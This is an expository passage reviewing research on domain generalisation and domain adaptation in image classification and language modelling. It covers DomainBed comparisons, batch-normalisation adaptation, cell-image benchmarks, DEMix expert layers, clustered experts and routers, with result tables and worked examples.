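In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for domain generalisation using DomainBed, a test suite that tunes and selects models the same way for every method. They found that pooled training, when carefully implemented and tuned, did at least as well as methods designed for domain generalisation.

In *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021) compared their method, mDSDI, with fourteen others under DomainBed's settings. They chose each model using held-out images from the training domains. The table gives percentage accuracy on the domain left out of training, averaged over all choices of that domain. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and DomainNet contains 345 classes in six styles.

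| Method | PACS | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 85.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| Group DRO | 84.4 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 64.8 |
| Domain-adversarial | 83.6 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 66.1 |
| Correlation alignment | 86.2 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| mDSDI | 86.2 | 48.1 | 42.8 | 67.9 |

On average, correlation alignment beats pooled training by 0.9 points and mDSDI beats it by 1.3. On DomainNet, group DRO scores 7.6 points lower than pooled training, perhaps because it puts most weight on the hardest training style even when the new style doesn't resemble it.

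*Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* (Wu, Chi and colleagues, 2023) collects WILDS results that are no more favourable. On Camelyon17's new hospital data, pooled training scores 70.3%, group DRO 68.4% and correlation alignment 59.5%, with large standard deviations of 6 to 8 points between training runs. On a WILDS dataset of satellite images, group DRO doesn't raise even worst-group accuracy, scoring 30.8% compared with 32.3% for pooled training.

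### The cost of erasing the domain

Erasing domain information can make errors unavoidable when class frequencies differ between domains. Suppose 10% of the images at one hospital show tumours and 50% at another. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses them labels the same share $p$ of images as tumours at each. Its error is at least $|p-0.1|$ at the first hospital and $|0.5-p|$ at the second. These add up to at least 0.4, so the average error over the two hospitals is at least 20%. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues identified this problem in 2019.

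Bui and colleagues make a broader argument with photographs and sketches of dogs and fish. The animal's outline appears in both, but only the photographs have backgrounds. A house in the background suggests a dog and an ocean suggests a fish, so a network that keeps only what photographs and sketches share discards a useful clue.

Their theorem expresses this with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. If $X$ is a picture from one training domain, $Y$ its label and $Z$ the features that it shares with the other domain, then

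$$I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the information about the label that only this domain provides. Whenever $\varepsilon$ is positive, shared features alone are less informative. But this is a statement about a training domain. In a new domain, the same background could be irrelevant or misleading.

Bui and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. They designed a new domain in which each digit's background resembled its background in one of the training domains. On this new domain, shared features alone gave 65.7% accuracy, domain-specific features alone gave 70.7%, and mDSDI, which uses both, gave 89.7%. The experiment therefore shows that a network can use a domain-specific clue when it remains valid, but not how often such clues remain valid in practice.

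### Domain-conditional predictors

*Domain Conditional Predictors for Domain Adaptation* (Monteiro, Gibert and colleagues, 2021) presents a network that uses domain information directly. One part learns to predict the domain from the picture, and an inner layer of that part produces a list of numbers $z$. These numbers set a scale and an offset for each channel in the main classifier, much as the user's robustness setting does in OAT.

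Both parts train together on $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{class}}+\lambda L_{\text{domain}}$, plus a small penalty on large changes to the channels' outputs. Unlike DILAM, which loads one of a few stored sets to match the weather, this network can compute a new combination for a domain that was not in its training data.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the choices of left-out style. All the networks are ResNet-50s except where stated.

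| Network | PACS, training styles | PACS, new style | DomainNet, training styles | DomainNet, new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 95.0 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 37.4 |
| Pooled, deeper (ResNet-101) | 95.0 | 84.0 | 62.3 | 38.7 |
| Domain-adversarial | 91.9 | 80.2 | – | – |
| Conditional | 95.5 | 85.2 | 66.2 | 42.1 |

Domain-adversarial training loses about 3 percentage points on the training styles. On new styles, it beats the ordinary pooled network only on sketches, by 78.7% to 74.6%. The conditional network does no worse on the training styles, and on DomainNet's it gains nearly 5 points.

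The conditional network's lead on new styles is less certain. For the results in the table, Monteiro and colleagues used the network from the point in training when it did best on the new style itself, which a developer couldn't do. When they chose that point by validation accuracy on the training styles instead, the network scored 80.9% on PACS and 41.3% on DomainNet. In Bui and colleagues' comparison, pooled training reached 85.5% and 40.9%, also without using the new style to choose. The two studies differ in other details, but a better-tuned baseline could remove most or all of the lead.

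The domain labels were also unnecessary. Without the domain loss, the network reached 85.3% on new PACS styles and 42.0% on DomainNet's. A linear classifier could still identify the training style from $z$ with 62% to 91% accuracy, depending on which style was left out, and from the final features of the ordinary pooled network with 90% to 98% accuracy. A generalist apparently keeps a good deal of domain information without being trained to, which may help explain why pooled training does well.

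### Learning to adapt from an unlabelled batch

In the stain example, a darkness of 5 could be a tumour at hospital A or healthy tissue at hospital B, so identifying the hospital takes a batch of images rather than one. If the stain adds $s$ and half the images in the batch show tumours, the average darkness is $s+4$, which is the right threshold for that hospital. A classifier that subtracts the batch average therefore works with any stain.

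ARM-BN trains a network for this situation. It is a version of adaptive risk minimisation, which Zhang, Marklund and colleagues introduced in 2021. Every training batch comes from a single domain, and the batch normalisation layers use that batch's mean and variance:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_d\,\mathbb{E}_{x_1,\dots,x_B\sim d}\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} L\big(f(x_i;\theta,\mu,\sigma^2),\,y_i\big)\right],$$

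where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from $x_1,\dots,x_B$. At a new hospital, the network computes them from unlabelled images in the same way. AdaBN makes the same replacement after ordinary training, so its weights have not adjusted to statistics from a single domain.

Wu and colleagues compare ARM-BN with their own method, MABN, which keeps the stored statistics and adapts only the scales and offsets. For each new domain, MABN takes a training step on a task that needs no labels, using 12 images for iWildCam and 32 for the other datasets. Earlier training on known domains prepares the scales and offsets so that this step also improves classification. The table gives results on new domains, in per cent.

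| Method | Camelyon17, accuracy | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 70.3 | 71.6 | 31.0 |
| ARM-BN | 87.2 | 70.3 | 23.7 |
| MABN | 92.4 | 78.4 | 38.3 |

ARM-BN gains 17 points on Camelyon17 but loses 7 points of macro F1 on iWildCam, probably because cameras differ in which animals they photograph as well as in background and light. The stain example has the same weakness. If only 10% of a new hospital's images show tumours, the average darkness is $s+2.4$ instead of $s+4$, and a threshold at the average misclassifies 40% of the healthy tissue, or 36% of all images.

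Another of Wu and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. On iWildCam, Tent scored 33.3% when it adapted the whole normalisation layer and 75.9% when it adapted only the scales and offsets.

MABN's adapted parameters seem to capture something about each camera. Accuracy was 78.4% with scales and offsets adapted to the right camera, 74.7% without adaptation, and 72.4% with scales and offsets adapted to another camera. Adaptation adds only 3.7 points, so part of MABN's lead over pooled training comes from how it trains the network before adaptation.

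### Cell images from other laboratories

*BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, 2026) compares methods that erase domain information with methods that adapt to it. The images show cells that were treated with chemical compounds and then stained. The network has to identify which of 2,000 compounds the cells received. It is trained on images from eight laboratories, its settings are chosen using images from a ninth, and it is tested on images from four more.

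Eight of the compounds are positive controls, which have strong effects and thousands of training images each. Another 293 form a reference set with about 80 public images each, and the rest have about 12 each. All the networks below are ResNet18s, and the figures are percentage accuracies averaged over three training runs. CS-ARM-BN is a variant of ARM-BN that uses images of untreated cells to stabilise the adaptation.

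| Method | All images | Positive controls | Reference set | Other compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 17.5 | 46.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Domain-adversarial | 17.0 | 46.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Correlation alignment | 20.1 | 50.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| AdaBN | 24.4 | 64.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Tent | 24.9 | 66.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| CS-ARM-BN | 25.6 | 66.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| ARM-BN | 26.0 | 66.5 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

AdaBN scores 6.9 points higher than pooled training just by computing new batch normalization statistics for each plate of cells. ARM-BN scores another 1.6 points higher, so most of its lead over pooled training comes from using the new images rather than from training the network to adapt to them. Almost all of AdaBN's gain is on the positive controls, which make up 36% of the test images.

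Topf and colleagues conclude from the domain-adversarial result that erasing domain information didn't help. Their figures for correlation alignment don't support such a general conclusion. Correlation alignment beat pooled training by 2.6 points, did about as well as ARM-BN on the reference set, and had the highest accuracy on the other compounds, though that was only 0.7%.

They attribute the poor results on most compounds partly to the change of laboratory. But they give no accuracy for new images from the training laboratories, so it remains possible that some of these compounds are nearly impossible to recognise in any laboratory. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model with no training for this task, identified the compound correctly in 41 of the 46,150 test images, compared with about 23 expected from guessing.

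*Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (Tong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does report both kinds of accuracy for a similar task. In the WILDS version of RxRx1, the network must identify which of over a thousand genetic changes a cell received, and the domains are experimental batches. During training, the paper's method, ABRA, alters the mean and spread of a batch's features in the direction that most increases the loss. The network then learns to classify both the original and altered features.

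| Method | Training batches (%) | New batches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 34.1 | 28.7 |
| AdaBN | 42.5 | 40.4 |
| ABRA, stored statistics | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| ABRA, new statistics | 41.0 | 39.3 |

ABRA with stored statistics nearly matches AdaBN on new batches without first needing a set of images from them. It also leads AdaBN by 9 points on the training batches. Computing new statistics removes that lead, so a laboratory that works mainly with known batches should keep the stored ones. The lead may be smaller in practice, because the test images for the training batches came from the same wells as the training images and may share details that images from new wells wouldn't.

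### Do gains carry over to other shifts?

A method that works at one new hospital may still fail at the next. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) tested larger networks, more pretraining, an additional type of layer and several ways of altering the training pictures. None consistently improved robustness across all the shifts. For example, pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data reduced the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 65.8, but reduced the error on artistic versions of ImageNet objects only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

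Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data and found that a method that helped with one shift tended to help with others. For 165 of the pairs, they created the shifts themselves by choosing which images to include in training:

- In a spurious correlation, an irrelevant property goes with the label in training but not in testing. Nearly all the squares might be red, for example.
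- In low data drift, some values of a property are rare in training.
- In an unseen data shift, some values are missing from training altogether.

Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. The exception was spurious correlation, where adding another shift barely lowered accuracy because the task was already so hard.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they measure improvement differently. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in accuracy on shifted data. Basart and colleagues also test whether the gain is larger than the improvement on ordinary data would explain. The table gives Basart and colleagues' error rates in per cent for two ways of altering training pictures. AugMix combines simple changes at random, and DeepAugment passes pictures through an image-processing network with randomly distorted weights.

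| Training | ImageNet photos | Artistic versions | Shop fronts, North America | Shop fronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

AugMix lowers the error in every column, so by Jeon and colleagues' measure its benefits carry over to new countries. Basart and colleagues count the French result as little or no help, because the error there is still about twice that in North America. DeepAugment is a real exception, since it helps with artistic versions but makes results worse on shop fronts. Random changes to texture and colour don't imitate the differences in architecture and design between French and North American shops.

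Jeon and colleagues' own results include exceptions to this tendency. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent. The real datasets are Camelyon17, iWildCam and the satellite images, and the pretrained networks were first trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Created shifts, from scratch | Created shifts, pretrained | Real datasets, from scratch | Real datasets, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
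| ResNet18, ordinary training | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Group DRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| AugMix | 69.0 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 68.1 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |

Without pretraining, AugMix and AutoAugment (another method of altering pictures) gain about 7 points on the created shifts but lose nearly 2 on the real datasets. With pretraining, they help on both. Whether a gain carries over to real datasets can therefore depend on pretraining as well as on the shifts.

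A new hospital is likely to bring a combined shift, in which the stain, scanner and patients all change at once. A method's results on just one of these changes may then be a poor guide to how well it will work there. In the stain example, subtracting the batch average corrects any change of stain perfectly, but it fails badly when the share of tumours changes too.

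## Text from different domains

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. This task is the same for court opinions, medical papers and news articles, and the developer usually knows where each training text came from, so these sources can be treated as known shifts. A 2021 network with separate experts for each source worked better when the experts' weights were inferred from the text than when it used the correct source label. Its advantage over an ordinary network nearly disappeared as the models grew.

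### Perplexity

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives token $x_t$ the probability $p(x_t|x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, its perplexity on a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t|x_{<t})\Big).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every actual token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

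The input here is the preceding text, and the label is the next token. Domains differ in which inputs are common and sometimes in the best prediction for the same input. After "The trial", a court opinion may well continue with "court" and a medical paper with "enrolled". Without information about the domain, a model has to divide its probability between the two words. This unavoidably makes its predictions less accurate, but usually only briefly, because a few more sentences reveal the domain.

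### One expert per domain

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) presents a conditional network for text. A transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. DEMix replaces every feed-forward layer with a set of experts, one per domain, and shares the other layers across domains. During training, a document's source determines which expert processes all its tokens.

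The eight training domains were newswire, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news sites, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews, with about 74 billion words in total. The networks had 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, counting one expert per layer. With all eight experts, the smallest had 512 million and the largest 7 billion. Each network trained for about 48 hours on 32 to 128 graphics processors. If the label is known, DEMix uses the same amount of computation per token as an ordinary "dense" network, which uses all its parameters for every text.

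### Inferring the domain with Bayes' rule

When the label is missing, DEMix weights the experts by how well each has predicted the text so far. The prediction is the mixture from the law of total probability,

$$p(x_t|x_{<t}) = \sum_j p(x_t|x_{<t}, D=j)\; p(D=j|x_{<t}),$$

and Bayes' rule gives the weights:

$$p(D=j|x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_{<t}|D=j)\,p(D=j)}{\sum_k p(x_{<t}|D=k)\,p(D=k)}.$$

Unlike Dodge and Karam's router for images, this method needs no extra parameters, because $p(x_{<t}|D=j)$ comes from the experts' predictions. But all the experts have to process the text.

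In a made-up example with a legal and a medical expert, both domains start at 50% and the text begins "The trial court".

| Word | Probability from legal expert | Probability from medical expert | Weight on legal afterwards | Weight on medical afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trial | 0.02 | 0.04 | 33% | 67% |
| court | 0.30 | 0.01 | 94% | 6% |

Before the word "court" appears, the mixture gives it a probability of $\tfrac13 \times 0.30 + \tfrac23 \times 0.01 \approx 0.107$. The legal expert would have given it 0.30, so not knowing the domain makes this prediction much worse.

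The mixture predicts a long text almost as well as the right expert does. It gives the whole text at least the right expert's probability multiplied by that domain's prior, $p(D=j)$. With eight equally likely domains, its total log loss is therefore at most $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ higher than the right expert's. Over the 1,024-token sequences in these experiments, that raises perplexity by at most 0.2%.

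Gururangan and colleagues tried three priors over domains. The first treats all domains as equally likely. The second is a running average of the weights from earlier sequences, with recent ones counting more. The third is estimated from 100 held-out sequences from the same source as the test text and then stays fixed. The last two assume that successive texts share a source, much as test-time adaptation assumes that successive pictures share a corruption.

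### Given labels against inferred weights

The table gives average perplexity on the eight training domains. Every network in it was trained on equal amounts of text from each domain. The "domain token" network is a dense network whose input has a marker naming the domain before each text. The inferred weights use the prior from held-out text.

| Network | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
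| Dense | 19.9 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Dense with domain token | 19.2 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| DEMix, given label | 18.4 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| DEMix, inferred weights | 17.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 13.4 |

The last two rows use the same trained network, and the inferred weights do better at every size. At 1.3 billion parameters, most of the improvement comes from Reddit, where perplexity falls from 30.6 to 28.1. DEMix estimated the Reddit text to be about 80% Reddit, 11% web pages and 8% news, so the label "Reddit" was too coarse. The comparison slightly favours the inferred weights, because they also benefit from averaging several experts' predictions.

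DEMix's advantage over the dense network shrank as the networks grew. With inferred weights, its lead fell from 2.1 points to 0.2, and with given labels it went from 1.5 points ahead to 0.2 behind. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that larger dense networks fit the different domains better without help. Too little training may also have contributed, since each expert received only an eighth of the text. At the largest size, the domain token worked as well as DEMix with inferred weights, so domain information was useful at that size even without separate parameters.

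Using the wrong expert does far more harm. Removing the expert for the domain under test from the smallest network and reweighting the other seven raised average perplexity from 18.2 to 28.5, and perplexity on court opinions from 8.9 to 20.9. With log perplexity as the score, the break-even formula implies that a hard router would have to pick the right expert about 82% of the time to beat the smallest dense network. The true requirement is probably higher, because a single wrong expert would usually do worse than a reweighted mixture of seven. At the largest size, the right expert does no better than the dense network on average, so even a perfect hard router would not help.

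### Text from new sources

Gururangan and colleagues also tested the networks on eight domains absent from training, including contracts, computer code, old books and tweets.

| Network | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 25.3 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| DEMix, best single expert | 28.8 | 23.8 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| DEMix, equal prior | 24.5 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| DEMix, running-average prior | 21.9 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 17.1 |
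| DEMix, prior from held-out text | 21.4 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

No single expert suits a new domain well. For example, DEMix spread its weight for COVID-19 papers over the medical expert and two news experts. The weighted experts clearly beat the dense network at the smallest size, but they lead by only 0.1 points at the largest, where DEMix also needs much more computation to run its eight experts.

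Separate experts are more useful when the developer can train on the new domain. Gururangan and colleagues copied the most suitable existing expert and trained only the copy, for at most an hour on eight processors. Adding one such expert for each new domain lowered the largest network's perplexity on those domains from 17.0 to 12.5, and its perplexity on the original domains stayed at 13.4. Training a whole dense network further made it progressively worse on the original domains.

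### Domains found by clustering

Large collections of web text often have no source labels. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, replaced the labels with clusters:

1. Represent each document by how often it uses each word, giving more weight to rare words.
2. Group the documents into clusters of equal size.
3. Make one copy of a pretrained language model for each cluster, and train each copy on its own cluster.
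4. For a new text, compute the same representation $h$ and weight expert $j$ in proportion to $e^{-\|h-c_j\|^2/0.1}$, where $c_j$ is the centre of its cluster.

The experts are separate models that share no parameters. The weights don't depend on the experts' predictions, so the system can skip all but the few experts with the highest weights.

Using two or more clusters always gave lower perplexity than training a single dense model on the same amount of text. The advantage grew with the amount of text, and 16 clusters worked best at the largest budget of 168 billion tokens. The advantage was smaller for models with 6.7 billion parameters than for those with 1.3 billion, which the researchers attribute to the larger model having already been pretrained with much more computation. Random clusters did much worse than clusters of related documents, so averaging several models doesn't explain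 the whole gain.

Lower perplexity did not always mean higher accuracy. On six text classification tasks, the dense model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 66.2% accuracy. The 16-cluster system averaged 65.4% when it ran one expert per text, 68.8% with four and 69.9% with all sixteen. With one expert, the system takes about as much computation as the dense model, and it was more accurate on only two of the six tasks.

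*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) studies how long to train one shared model before splitting it into specialists. A token of shared training can help all $K$ domains but a specialist token helps only one, so splitting is better once a specialist token lowers its own domain's loss more than $K$ times as much as a shared token lowers the average loss. With 16 clusters and models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, they found that larger models needed more shared training to reach that point. This is consistent with DEMix's shrinking lead under a fixed training time, although DEMix shares its attention layers throughout.

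### How well a router recognises the domain

Two studies of routers show how well a system can identify the domain of a question. The routers in both studies choose among separate models, so neither study measures the effect of sharing parameters.

In *MoDEM*, Simonds, Kurniawan and Lau (2024) trained a router to sort questions into maths, health, science, coding and "other". It was 97% accurate on new questions from its training datasets, but 81% accurate on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. On MMLU it correctly classified 97% of the maths questions but only 53% of those in "other". Some errors reflect debatable labels. The benchmark mapping labelled a question about natural burial as health, for example, while the router classified it as "other".

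The harm from these errors depends on which domains the router confuses. In the larger version of MoDEM, science and coding questions go to the same model, so confusing the two doesn't change which model answers. Even with routing errors, that version answered 87.7% of MMLU questions correctly, slightly more than its science and coding model alone (86.1%) or its "other" model alone (86.0%).

*ScoutRoute* (Bharucha and Pandhare, 2026) predicted which of four benchmarks a question came from and used a small model's internal signals to choose among five larger models. The chosen model answered correctly 67.8% of the time, compared with about 35% for a random choice and 82.7% for an "oracle" router. *ScoutRoute* describes an oracle that receives the true domain labels, but does not state whether the 82.7% belongs to it or to a router that always picks a model with the right answer, so the 15-point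 gap can't be attributed to errors in identifying the domain. It also gives no score for using the best single model throughout, which would show whether routing was worthwhile.

### Recent experts within one model

Many current language models use a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few small feed-forward networks, called experts, for each token. These experts need not correspond to domains. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that a standard model of this kind grouped tokens by features such as being a preposition or a definite article.

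EMO encourages experts to specialise by topic without domain labels. During training, it averages the router's probabilities over a whole document, keeps a pool of the experts with the highest averages, and routes each of the document's tokens only to experts in that pool. The resulting groups of experts correspond to topics such as health and US politics. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed domain labels are ambiguous, hard to obtain for all the training text, and too rigid for new domains.

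EMO and a standard model each had 128 experts and 14 billion parameters in total, and each was trained on a trillion tokens. EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard model on four of five groups of benchmarks and 0.4 higher on the fifth, though the paper describes the two as matching. EMO has the advantage when memory is too limited to hold all the experts. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered EMO's accuracy by about 1 point and the standard model's by about 10.

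Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, combined domain experts whose owners could not share their data. Each owner trains a new expert, and the part of the router that selects it, alongside a frozen public model. The developer then joins the experts into one model without training them together. Averaged over 31 tasks, the combined model scored 41% higher than the public model in relative terms. Much of that gain may come from data the public model never saw, but Shi and colleagues report that FlexOlmo also beat a fairer baseline, a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation.

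A developer can also use domain labels in training and deploy a network that doesn't need them. *CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) divided a dense network's weights into groups and measured how each domain's training examples would change each group. A group becomes mostly shared if several domains would change it in similar ways, but learns mostly from one domain if that domain would change it strongly, and differently from the others. The deployed network keeps its original structure and has no router.

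Meng and colleagues compared CORTEX with the best of six alternatives on each of six domains, including law, biomedicine and code. CORTEX had the lowest loss on five of the six at both 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Its average lead across the domains corresponds to about 3% lower perplexity at the smaller size and 1.7% at the larger. The lead again shrinks as the model grows, though the comparison covers only two sizes.
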